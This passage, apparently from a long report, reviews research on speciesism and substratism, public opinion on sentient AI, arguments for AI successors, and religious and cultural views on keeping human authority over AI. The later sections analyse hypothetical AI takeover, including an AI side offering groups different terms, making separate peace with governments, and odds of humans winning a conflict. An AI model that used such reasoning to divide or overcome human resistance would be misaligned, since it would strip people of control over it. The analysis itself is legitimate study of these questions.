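| Human or less intelligent chimpanzee | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Human or equally intelligent chimpanzee | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Human or more intelligent chimpanzee | 53% | 18% | 29% |
| Human or monkey | 85% | 8% | 6% |
| Human or alien from a species with basic minds | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Human or alien from a species with advanced minds | 55% | 36% | 9% |

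The last three rows average four dilemmas each, in which the individuals' own mental capacities varied.

When the chimpanzee was just as intelligent as the human, 70% of participants still put the human first, so superior minds cannot be the main reason people do this. Caviola and colleagues conclude that species membership matters more than mental capacity. That is true on average, but the evidence is weaker in the third row, where the chimpanzee was more intelligent. There, 53% put the human first, which was not a statistically significant majority. This row may be the most relevant to AI, since an AI system capable of governing humanity would presumably also be more intelligent than humans.

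The preference for humans also depended on the alternative. Participants favored humans over aliens less often than they favored humans over monkeys, even when members of the alien species typically had minds as basic as a monkey's. When the choice was between helping an alien with an advanced mind and a human with a basic one, the average answer was almost exactly "flip a coin". Since people evidently don't treat all non-humans alike, we can't infer from their answers about chimpanzees where they would rank AI.

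Some participants also did not accept the premise. In an earlier study in the series, the researchers excluded 41 of 296 people because they rated the chimpanzees' mental capacities lower than the humans', even though the instructions had described them as exactly equal.

Caviola and colleagues then asked why species matters to people. In their story, an accident traps some chimpanzees and some cognitively impaired humans of similar ability. A rescuer, either a human or a chimpanzee, must decide which group gets food. Many participants thought each rescuer should favor its own species, a view the researchers call species-relativism. Some also leaned toward species-absolutism, the view that humans are worth more no matter who is choosing.

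### Children and the number of animals

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) ran two studies with 622 adults and children aged five to nine. Participants chose between saving people and saving dogs or pigs, with varying numbers on each side. Almost all the adults chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued one dog's life as much as one person's. They valued pigs less than dogs, but most still chose ten pigs over one human.

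The adults' answers look like the indifference to quantity that Baron and Spranca expected of protected values. But 100 is a fairly small number, and someone who thought a human was worth 1,000 dogs would give the same answer as someone who thought no number of dogs could be enough.

Wilks and colleagues concluded that people probably learn from their society, and fairly late, that humans matter far more than animals. This is plausible, though children also differ from adults in many other ways, including how they think about numbers and how many strangers are among the people they care about. The change with age may not be steady, since McGuire, Fry and Faber (2025) found that adolescents were more speciesist than adults about farmed animals.

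If people learn this ranking, children who grow up talking to AI systems every day might learn to rank machines differently than their parents did. They could come to see AI systems as friends, or as appliances that talk.

### Robots that pass for human

Substratism, the machine equivalent of speciesism, means giving a being less moral weight because it is made of silicon rather than living tissue. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) tested for something very similar in six experiments about robots that nobody could tell apart from humans.

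In most of the experiments, participants saw a photograph of a real person. Some read that it showed a human and others that it showed an advanced robot. In the second experiment, with 301 people, the employee shown worked in a pharmacy. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants expected to feel much more comfortable shopping there if the employee was human (9.11) than if it was the supposed robot (5.35). They expected to feel least comfortable with an actual humanoid robot (3.92). When they rated how much the employee seemed to have consciousness and a soul, the human scored 8.60 and the supposed robot 1.68.

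Another experiment, with 201 people, described the robot as "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". Participants still rated it lower as a shop assistant (5.27, against 6.83 for the human). The gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether people saw the assistant as a living being with qualities such as consciousness and empathy. De Freitas and colleagues infer that people deny robots these inner qualities because robots are not biological, and like them less as a result. The statistics are consistent with this, but the researchers only measured these beliefs in this experiment and did not vary them, so the order of cause and effect is partly an assumption. The data were also rather noisy, since the woman described as human scored only 7.62 out of 10 for being a living organism.

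It is debatable whether all of this is prejudice. Participants read that the robot could look, move, talk and work like a human. That does not establish that it feels anything, and a person can doubt that it does without being prejudiced against machines. The chimpanzee dilemmas had less of this problem because their premise was that the minds were equal.

Another of the experiments suggests that some of the discomfort does depend on such doubts. Two hundred people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, then wrote about why the argument was probably true. Those who heard that robots could be conscious expected to feel more comfortable in a store with robot staff (5.11, against 3.88) and were more interested in having a robot as a companion (3.50, against 1.87), even though they also felt more strongly that robots blur the line between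 humans and machines.

The final experiment is the best evidence of bias. The 519 participants all read about a robot indistinguishable from humans "both physically and mentally". One group also read that these robots work in radioactive mines until the radiation kills them, and another read that they wear out naturally. On a scale from 0 to 100, moral concern for the robots averaged 35 among people who read about the mines, 49 among those who read about natural wear, and 51 among those who read neither. People who read about the mines also thought the robots less able to understand that something was harming them. A robot's job should not change its mental abilities, so the researchers think people play down the minds of beings they exploit, as meat eaters have been found to do with livestock. Participants may also have assumed that engineers would not build a miner that could suffer.

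Not everyone was biased against robots. In one experiment, 610 people completed a version of the Speciesism Scale adapted to robots two days beforehand. The 35% with the lowest scores rated a robot shop assistant about as highly as a human one, provided they knew from the start that it was a robot.

De Freitas and colleagues recruited all the participants in their six experiments through Prolific, the same online platform that the Collective Intelligence Project used. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared 1,510 Americans from Prolific with 1,099 from a more representative sample and found that the Prolific users had less moral concern for AI. The six experiments may therefore overstate how cold people in general are toward robots. They also concerned robots that serve people, mostly in shops, so they provide no direct evidence about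 robots that give people orders.

### What Americans would grant a sentient AI

That comparison comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, has run since 2021. It asks about "sentient" AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first wave, with 1,232 Americans. The percentages leave out people with no opinion.

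| Statement | Agreed in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Society should protect sentient AIs from people who would deliberately cause them pain | 82% |
| AIs should be subservient to humans | 80% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% |
| There should be welfare standards to protect sentient AIs | 59% |
| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count | 48% |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 37% |

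Support for legal rights was almost the same in 2023, at 38%. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI grew from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024, the latest wave with published figures. In 2023, 63% also supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and other polls have found majorities against superintelligence too.

People could support a ban on sentient AI to spare AI systems from suffering or to keep humans from having a rival. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), a one-time supplement to the survey, found that people who were more in favor of bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids tended to be less concerned about how people treat AI systems. Compassion for AI is therefore probably not the main reason for most supporters.

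*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) surveyed 300 Americans and found that substratism, a prejudice against AI systems, was among the four strongest predictors of how much moral concern people have for those systems. The other three were being a science fiction fan, having positive feelings about AI, and believing that technology can have something like a spirit. The substratism result is only weakly informative, because prejudice against AI systems and a lack of moral concern for them are nearly the same thing. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Sentience Institute ran another wave of its AIMS survey in 2025 and is studying substratism further.

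### How bad the end of humanity seems

If people value humanity's place in the world for its own sake, they should regard its disappearance as a special kind of loss. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes:

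- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, after which humanity can recover
- a catastrophe that kills everyone

Most agreed that the third outcome, extinction, was the worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because extinction would also prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do. Just under a quarter of the main British sample agreed with him, which means they found extinction "uniquely bad".

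The numbers in the question partly explain this. With a world population of 8 billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion, so someone who only counts deaths will find the first step four times as bad. To find extinction uniquely bad, a person has to think that losing humanity's future is worse than the extra 4.8 billion deaths in the first step.

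Other versions of the question shifted the focus away from the deaths. Nearly half of participants found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. About half did when told that humanity would otherwise recover and go on for a very long time, and about three-quarters did when also told that this long future would be far better than the present.

These results suggest that many people care about humanity's long-term future but do not think of it unless prompted. Polls about AI rule that do not mention the distant future may therefore be measuring views about the next decade or so. The sterilization version is the closest to a peaceful replacement by AI, in which nobody dies early but no new generation follows, although nothing took humanity's place in the study. AI systems that continued science and art might give some comfort to people who dread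 extinction because it would end both, but not to those who dread it because there would be no more people.

### The case for AI successors

Some technologists think it could be good for AI systems to take humanity's place. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would inherit the world. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that the handover is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of fearing it. The writer Daniel Faggella hopes for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life.

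In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls a party at which Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist for treating silicon-based life as inferior. Page's complaint contains the main moral argument for AI succeeding humanity. If a being's moral weight depends on its mind and not on what it is made of, and AI minds could have everything that makes human minds valuable, then a world full of such minds could be at least as good as one full of humans.

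In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom questions whether AI minds would have what makes human minds valuable. He imagines a society with astonishing technology and nobody conscious to enjoy it, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. If AI successors felt nothing, replacing humans with them would be purely a loss, and it might be very hard to tell beforehand whether they felt anything.

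Another philosopher, Bernard Williams, argued against the idea that people must judge such matters from a neutral point of view. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans. Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?" On this view, people can side with humans out of loyalty, without proof that humans are superior. The participants who thought a chimpanzee should rescue chimpanzees seem to have had a similar idea.

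The comparison between AI successors and children also has problems. Parents usually have some say in whether to have children, but a handful of companies could build a successor without the consent of the other people it would replace. Children don't take over by ending their parents' line, either. And even if AI minds were as valuable as human ones, that would be an argument for having both.

The public seems unlikely to welcome successors, even ones that arrived gradually by merging with humans. In the 2021 AIMS survey, 63% supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans and 65% a ban on robot-human hybrids. The 2023 supplement asked about uploading human minds into computers, and Pauketat and colleagues report general opposition. One question listed benefits, including longer lives free of biological disease and greater intelligence, and drawbacks, including the possibility that uploaded people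 would no longer be truly human. But uploaded minds and hybrids are not the same as a worthy successor, and some people may have doubted that the technology would work.

### From mattering more to being in charge

How people rank humans and AI systems leaves open who they think should be in charge. All four combinations make sense:

| | AI systems may hold final authority | Humans must hold final authority |
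|---|---|---|
| Humans matter more | An AI guardian governs for humans' benefit | Humans govern and use AI systems as tools |
| AI systems matter as much | A worthy successor decides the future | AI systems have rights but no power over humans |

People often put someone's welfare first and still let someone else make the decisions. Parents who think their child matters more than anyone else in the hospital still let the surgeon decide where to cut. Ranking humans first can even be a reason to accept AI rule, because if human welfare is all that counts, people should want whichever ruler provides the most of it, and that could be an AI system.

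The bottom-right combination is familiar from politics. Foreign residents have legal rights in most countries but usually cannot vote in national elections. Indians could demand independence on the grounds that Britain had no right to govern India, without believing that British lives were worth less than Indian ones.

Some Americans hold a version of this last view about AI. In 2021, 80% said AIs should be subservient to humans and 37% said sentient AIs should have legal rights. Those figures add up to 117%, so at least 17% agreed with both. By the same reasoning, at least 55% said that AIs should be subservient and also that sentient AIs deserve respect. These minimums are approximate because the group with no opinion differed slightly between questions, and the statement about subservience did not mention sentience.

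In the 2023 supplement, agreement that AI should be subservient was not clearly related to fear of AI or to moral concern for it. If people wanted AI to be subservient mainly because they thought little of it, those who cared about its treatment should have agreed less. But when most people agree with a statement, as they did in 2021, their answers vary less and correlations are harder to detect. "Subservient" is also vague. A civil servant serves the public but still decides who gets a building permit, so some of the 80% might accept an AI government if they thought of it as a servant.

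The two forms of speciesism have different implications for AI rule. A species-relativist who extended the idea to machines would expect AI rulers to favor other AI systems, and might even think this proper, so they would have good reason not to want to be ruled by AI. A species-absolutist thinks everyone, including AI systems, ought to put humans first, so their belief in human superiority would give them no reason to object to an AI government that reliably did so. The people who rank humans highest may therefore not be the most opposed to AI rule.

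Someone who believes that humans matter more needs a further premise to conclude that humans must rule. The premise could be that only humans can be trusted to put humans first, though good enough guarantees could resolve that concern. It could also be that self-government is part of what makes human lives worth living, or that humans are owed it, however well anyone else would govern them.

Researchers could find out which premise people rely on by asking whether they would accept each of two AI governments. Both keep humans safe and cannot break their promises, but one always puts human interests first, while the other weighs human and AI interests equally. If people mainly object to losing their rank, many more should accept the first government than the second. If they object to being governed by AI at all, they should reject both about equally often.

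## Religious teaching and cultural differences on human authority

Many religions teach that God put humans in charge of the rest of creation. On this view, humans have authority because God appointed them, so an AI system that governed better would still have no claim to it. Humans also may not trade that authority away, just as someone who manages a farm for its owner may not sell it, however good the price. People who see themselves as God's stewards could therefore have a reason that secular people lack to call human control non-negotiable.

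Whether they do depends on what they think God forbids them to hand over, and religious bodies have given different answers.

### What the Vatican reserves for humans

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI approved by Pope Francis, starts from the belief that God made humans in his image and called them to cultivate and care for the world. It holds that only a human is a moral agent, meaning someone who chooses freely, follows a conscience and accepts the consequences. Because an AI system cannot do this, the note places responsibility for the system's actions on the people who design, run and use it.

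This position leaves a lot of room for delegation. The Vatican welcomes AI in farming, education and climate forecasting, and judges each use by whether it respects human dignity and serves the common good. It warns against depending too heavily on AI for decisions, but does not treat following an AI system's results as wrong in itself. People who do so remain "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". A Catholic hospital could let an AI system set drug doses, as long as a human was responsible for the results.

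The Vatican is much stricter about killing. It quotes Francis: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Some of its reasons are practical, such as the danger of an arms race, but it also argues that machines lack the human capacity for moral judgment, an objection that a more accurate weapon would not answer. It also worries that algorithms that judge people by their past behavior could leave no room for mercy or for the hope that people can change, and greater accuracy would not fully answer that worry either.

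The prohibition on idolatry also limits the authority Christians can give AI. The Vatican warns that people risk making AI a substitute for God if they turn to it as something greater than themselves and share their responsibilities with it. Christians don't weigh idolatry against its benefits, so if AI rule were idolatrous, no conditions could make it acceptable. But people can obey a government without worshipping it. Early Christians paid taxes to Roman emperors while refusing to sacrifice to them, and a Catholic could treat an AI government the same way.

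The note does not discuss a peaceful arrangement that leaves AI systems with final authority. Its view of responsibility seems to count against such an arrangement, because humans would remain responsible for a government they could no longer correct. A Catholic who followed this reasoning would insist on at least an off-switch, but the Vatican does not go that far. It observes that control over AI may diminish as systems learn more independently, and asks how to ensure they still work for people's good. It also considers misuse by malicious people more pressing than the theoretical risks of AI itself.

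Pope Leo XIV has kept to these positions and made AI a priority. His 2026 encyclical, "Magnificent Humanity", called for robust regulation, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). On October 30, at a Vatican meeting co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, he told AI researchers that machines are tools, not persons, and should have neither legal status nor the power to make life-or-death decisions. Denying AI systems legal status would complicate any settlement, since a system without it could not ordinarily sign a treaty or hold public office.

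Leo may also be applying the rule about life-or-death decisions to more than weapons. *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* (Hale, 2026) quotes him telling an institute of public administration in August that a serious problem today is that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". To officials, this could have suggested decisions about hospital beds or disability payments as well as drones. But in October he applied the words "most urgent" to international institutions that could put agreed ethical principles into practice, with independent oversight and remedies for harm.

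### How far evangelical statements go

The broadest refusal comes from American evangelicals. In 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published a statement of principles with more than 60 signatories. According to ERLC's *What just happened?*, the signatories denied that any technology should "ever be used to usurp or subvert" the dominion that God entrusted "solely to humanity". They also denied that humans "can or should cede" their moral responsibilities to "any form of AI that will ever be created".

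The second denial covers every future system, so it would apply even to a better machine. The signatories did accept AI that informs and aids human moral decisions. As written, the denial is close to a sacred value, although nobody asked the signatories to look for counterexamples or offered them anything in return for giving it up. They also may not have been thinking about government. In Genesis, dominion means authority over fish, birds and other living things, which has little bearing on who should make laws.

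Later Southern Baptist statements are milder. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting adopted *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which Lifeway (2026), the denomination's publishing arm, calls the first denominational statement on AI. The delegates affirmed that humans alone bear moral responsibility for the technology, and favored engaging with it in hope over "uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". They did not repeat the clause about usurping human dominion, but they did state that no technology will ever be able to usurp God's sovereignty.

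The two beliefs can lead to different responses to AI rule. Someone who thinks nothing should ever usurp humanity's place has a reason to resist it at any cost, while someone who is certain that nothing can usurp God's place may see the loss of human control as grave but temporary, because God will still bring the world to its proper end.

Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), the newest of these documents, is mainly about churches. In it, the denomination's leaders allow ministers to use AI with care for research, writing and editing, but never as a replacement for counseling or personal discipleship. They write that nobody can automate or outsource disciple making "in the name of efficiency and convenience". People talk about taboo trade-offs this way, but the leaders here hold the minister's work sacred, and their restriction would still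 apply under an AI government that left churches alone.

### Jewish and Muslim sources

Christian and Jewish leaders, including the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed a joint statement in Rome in October 2025. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes their "collective moral red line" that nobody should build superintelligence until people agree it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public".

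The signatories call this a red line, but, as in the polls, the ban is conditional, and anyone who met all three conditions could go ahead. The requirement that superintelligence be "controllable" rules out any system that no human could overrule, however safe it was. The signatories also insist that AI can truly serve humanity only by remaining a tool, so their position excludes rule by AI even though it allows superintelligence on certain terms.

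Older Jewish texts contain the more radical idea that people may decide for themselves even when they have the best possible evidence that they are wrong. In a well-known story in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven is ritually pure. A voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua answers that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority prevails. The rabbis can overrule the voice because God has given them the job of interpreting the law.

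If the heavenly voice were an AI system that is always right, the story would be an argument for human authority that no improvement in AI could defeat. But the rabbis were defending their right to interpret religious law, not humanity's right to run the world, so a rabbi today could accept the story's teaching and still let an AI system manage the electricity grid.

In a comparable passage in the Quran, God announces that he will place a steward on the earth, and the angels ask why he would appoint a creature that will spread corruption and shed blood. God replies that he knows what they do not. In another verse, God offers "the trust" to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear, and humans take it on. In both passages, humans receive their role despite doubts about how well they will perform it. A Muslim could conclude that an AI system would have no right to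 take over even if it had a better record. But Islam has no single authority comparable to the pope, and the passages don't specify how much of the trust a steward may delegate.

Muslim and Jewish representatives have also joined the Vatican in a more modest position by signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics in January 2023. Its principles include transparency, fairness and human responsibility for what machines do. Developers and governments could follow its call to use AI responsibly while still delegating a great deal to AI.

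### Buddhist and Shinto views

Buddhists also signed the Rome Call, in Hiroshima in 2024, but Buddhist writing on AI tends to be less concerned with human rank. The roboticist Masahiro Mori argued in *The Buddha in the Robot* that robots have Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. On this view, no sharp line separates people from machines, and there is no doctrine of a God who appointed humans to rule. A Buddhist would more naturally ask whether AI systems reduce suffering and whether the people building them act out of greed. Some might regard refusing to give up control as a form of attachment, which Buddhists consider a cause of suffering.

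Shinto, the indigenous religion of Japan, has no founder, no creed and no body that issues teaching on new technology. Its followers honor *kami*, spirits or sacred powers that can inhabit mountains, trees and objects. This belief makes it easier to treat a machine with respect, but does not imply that people should obey it. The tradition does not clearly require or forbid human control over machines.

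| Source | What must stay with humans | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Vatican | Decisions to kill, and responsibility for every use of AI | Absolute on these points, otherwise responsible use |
| ERLC, 2019 statement | Dominion over creation, and moral accountability | Absolute |
| Southern Baptist Convention, 2023 resolution | Moral responsibility | Responsible use |
| Christian and Jewish statement, 2025 | Control of superintelligence | A condition for building it |
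| Talmud and Quran | Interpreting the law, and stewardship of the earth | Could support an absolute duty, but written long before AI |
| Buddhist and Shinto traditions | Nothing specific | No special concern with control |

### Refusing to agree and refusing to submit

Even an absolute duty to keep human control would not necessarily require fighting for it. Catholic teaching on war requires "serious prospects of success" before a government may resort to force, and the harm done must not exceed the harm prevented. In the bargaining example, humans had a 0.2 chance of winning, which a strict reader might already find too low. At 0.05, a war would be very hard to justify under this teaching.

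Followers of the Abrahamic religions have also long lived under rulers they did not choose. Paul told Christians in Rome to be subject to the governing authorities, who were pagans. In the third century, the Babylonian rabbi Samuel ruled that "the law of the kingdom is the law", so Jews had to obey the civil law of their Persian rulers. But in both cases, believers were to disobey if the state ordered them to worship its gods.

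These precedents suggest an attitude that the experiments on sacred values did not test. A believer might refuse to negotiate away human authority, because it is not theirs to give, but still live peacefully under an AI government that took power anyway, and cooperate with it. However, Paul and Samuel were writing about human rulers. An evangelical who thinks God gave dominion to humanity alone may see an AI system as fundamentally different from a Persian king.

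### What believers themselves think

Believers often disagree with official doctrine, so these texts are weak evidence of what their readers would do. The main survey of churchgoers, by Lifeway, asked about AI's influence on Christianity rather than human control over AI. It found that 61% of Protestant churchgoers in the United States are concerned about that influence, 28% are not, and 11% are unsure. Respondents may have been thinking of fake sermons or chatbots that misquote the Bible. The survey covered only churchgoers, so it cannot show whether they worry more than secular Americans.

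Many people in the wider public also want to keep AI out of religion. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of American adults, many of whom rarely attend church, said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

Two lines of research suggest that religion could affect attitudes to AI rule in opposite ways. In three studies of Americans and Palestinians by Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, people who took part in religious ritual more often were more likely to treat a preference as sacred, and the link was stronger among those who thought their group was under threat. If this extends to AI, devout people who see it as a threat to humanity would be the most likely to refuse any deal that gives up human control.

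*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) found that religion can also make people more open to AI. In a series of experiments with 2,462 participants, those prompted to think about God were more willing to consider AI recommendations on matters from food to investment funds. The researchers argue that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans are fallible, so human advisers lose some of their advantage over AI.

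A person can ignore a recommendation, so these experiments provide little evidence about authority. But they show that religious belief doesn't automatically lead people to trust humans over machines. A religious person may believe both that God appointed humans to look after the world and that humans are sinners who do it badly.

### Robots in the pulpit

Clergy had the highest repugnance score of any occupation in the study of which jobs Americans would keep for humans. That study was a survey, while *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) examined how worshippers responded to actual robots.

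The first study took place at Kodaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto where an android called Mindar, modeled on the bodhisattva of compassion, preaches to visitors. The researchers surveyed 398 people who had heard either Mindar or a human priest. Those who heard Mindar found the preacher less credible and gave smaller donations. Visitors were not randomly assigned to a preacher, so the two audiences may have differed in other ways.

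The second study fixed this problem. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, researchers randomly assigned 239 people to hear the same sermon from either a human priest or a humanoid robot. The robot was again less credible and brought in less money. In the third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online and found it less credible when the researchers attributed it to an AI program, partly because they doubted a program could think or feel.

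The donations are better evidence than most surveys offer, because giving less was a real choice. But many people who listened to a robot still gave something, so the lower donations don't amount to a refusal. The worshippers were also judging credibility more than authority. A preacher asks people to believe things they cannot check, and it helps if the preacher seems to believe them too. A tax office doesn't need to seem sincere, so someone who would not take spiritual advice from a robot might still accept a tax bill from one.

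### Wanting control and wanting connection

People's ideas about authority come from culture as well as religion. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge and colleagues (2024) argue that the wish to control AI reflects a particular idea of the self. In European American culture, they suggest, people see themselves as individuals who should shape their surroundings. In Chinese culture, people more often see themselves as part of their surroundings and think their surroundings should shape them. African Americans draw on both ideas.

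A pilot study with 373 people partly supported this. Participants chose among seven pictures showing how much a person should influence the environment and how much the environment should influence the person. Chinese participants wanted more influence to come from the environment than either American group did, but the two American groups did not differ significantly.

In the main study, each participant read about one future AI system, such as one that managed a home, helped people learn or protected endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control the system and to feel connected with it, and then chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. The percentages below come from converting the average score on each pair.

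| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 127 | 105 | 116 |
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer AI that has feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer AI that interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Chinese participants cared less about control than both American groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. But cultural group accounted for only 5% of the variation in the importance of control, compared with 17% for the importance of connection and 33% for how active and independent people wanted AI to be. The gap between European Americans and Chinese on control was about half a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would value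 control more than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The last row is the most relevant to AI rule. About half of the Chinese participants preferred AI that interacts with people on terms set by the AI, yet the Chinese average for the importance of control was still well above the middle of the scale. Perhaps many wanted AI that decides when to interact with them but that they could still overrule. The study covered helpful systems in homes, schools and factories, none of which governed anyone.

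Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, their measures were new, and the groups differed in more than culture. The Chinese participants were about nine years younger on average, and 70% of them were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The groups' results still differed after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but other differences between the samples could have affected the results.

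Habits in using rating scales are another possible cause. Earlier research has found that East Asians tend to avoid the ends of a scale more than Americans do. This would pull a high score toward the middle, which fits the Chinese ratings of control. It could not explain the ratings of connection, because the Chinese and European American averages were on opposite sides of the midpoint. The finding about connection is therefore more secure than the one about control.

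Later work has mostly followed up on connection. In a preregistered study of 984 adults, Chinese and Japanese people living in East Asia had more favorable attitudes toward social relationships with chatbots than people living in the United States did. *AI and culture* (2024), a review, suggests that people in individualist cultures may see AI as something outside themselves that threatens their autonomy, while those in collectivist cultures may see it as an extension of themselves. If so, a lower rating for control might not mean a greater willingness to be ruled. People who see AI as part of themselves might seldom worry about controlling it but still object strongly if somebody else took control of it.

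### Does animism explain comfort with machines?

A popular explanation for such differences is animism, the belief that objects, plants and places can have spirits. According to this explanation, East Asians welcome robots as fellow beings because Shinto and some forms of Buddhism allow for such spirits, while people raised in Christian cultures see a robot as either a lifeless tool or a monster. Advocates often mention the Buddhist temple in Japan that has held funerals for hundreds of Aibo robot dogs.

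Some evidence supports part of this story. Ge and colleagues cite a four-country study in which Germans and Americans had a more human-centered view of a robot's mind than Koreans and Japanese. In the study of 984 adults, the East Asians' greater tendency to see human qualities in technology explained the difference in attitudes to chatbots. But people can come to see human qualities in machines without religious belief, for instance by growing up with friendly robots in cartoons. Americans do it too. Ge and colleagues note, for example, that NASA staff held a funeral for a Mars rover.

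Japan is often not among the countries most at ease with machines, which suggests that animism is not the main cause. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries about negative attitudes to robots. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants came from online communities of Aibo enthusiasts, so the samples did not represent their countries, but this was true of all seven.

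Much larger surveys of trust in AI show a similar pattern. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Japan was among the least trusting countries, and Nigeria, where nearly everyone is Christian or Muslim, was among the most trusting. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

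Economic growth fits this pattern better than animism does. People whose lives have improved quickly alongside new technology have reason to expect further improvement, and the economies of China and Nigeria have grown far faster than Japan's since 2000. But part of the gap may come from the samples, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach educated people in cities, who have the most to gain from AI.

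Growth does not explain everything either. South Korea is a rich country with a large Christian minority, yet in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% of Americans. That was the lowest share of any country surveyed.

Trust in government may also matter, since people are likely to fear AI less if they expect competent regulation. In the same Pew survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. A comparison of a few dozen countries cannot separate the effect of trust from that of growth, because the two often go together. People who like AI may also be more optimistic about regulating it.

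Animism may be better at explaining differences between individuals. Pauketat and Anthis found that Americans who believe technology can have something like a spirit tend to have more moral concern for AI. Some people in every country seem to hold such beliefs, and they may well treat machines more kindly. But people can be kind to a machine without obeying it, as when a family holds a funeral for a robot dog.

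### Could the value bind humanity as a whole?

The 2019 evangelical statement comes closest to treating human authority as sacred in the strict sense, because its signatories refused to cede dominion or moral responsibility to any AI system, however good. The Vatican is as strict about machines that choose to kill, and its view of responsibility makes permanent AI rule hard to accept. Both positions are doctrine, which doesn't show whether believers themselves hold human authority sacred. The best test is whether a generous offer for giving it up makes people angrier than a poor one, and researchers have not run that test with Catholics or Southern Baptists.

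There is much stronger evidence that people across cultures strongly prefer human control than that they share a sacred value about it. The preference appeared in every group that Ge and colleagues studied, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in all nine countries surveyed by Jungherr and colleagues. Most participants in the Global Dialogues, who came from dozens of countries, also thought AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The traditions that offer the best grounds for treating human control as sacred rely on a God who appointed humans as stewards, and billions of people do not believe in such a God.

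Those people could have other reasons to refuse. A Chinese nationalist might reject AI rule as fiercely as a Southern Baptist would, but to protect China's sovereignty. If many groups refuse the same settlement to protect different things, an AI side could offer each of them different terms. It might promise churches complete freedom over worship and ministry, and promise governments that they would keep their borders and flags. Some groups would accept such terms, and others would see them as a bribe.

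Disagreement among humans would matter even if most of them refused AI rule, because AI systems could make a separate peace with any willing government. This would worsen the odds for the countries that still refused. Suppose humanity's chance of winning a conflict is 0.2 if all countries resist together, but 0.1 if those with half of the world's military strength accept AI rule. A determined minority could also prevent a settlement from bringing peace. If one person in a hundred were prepared to resist AI rule by force, that would be more than 80 million people.

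## How far people hand decisions to AI in everyday use

Many Americans who use AI want it kept out of certain decisions entirely. Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 adults online in July 2026 and found that 68% used AI for personal purposes. When asked about hiring, loans, college admissions, parole and priority for medical procedures, between 45% and 54% said AI should play no part in each decision. Because 68% and 54% add up to 122%, at least 22% of respondents must both use AI personally and want it kept out of the decision that drew the most objections.

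People mostly choose when to use AI for their own purposes, but the five decisions on the list are ones an institution makes about someone else. A person could ask a chatbot to improve their loan application and still object to a bank letting AI reject it.

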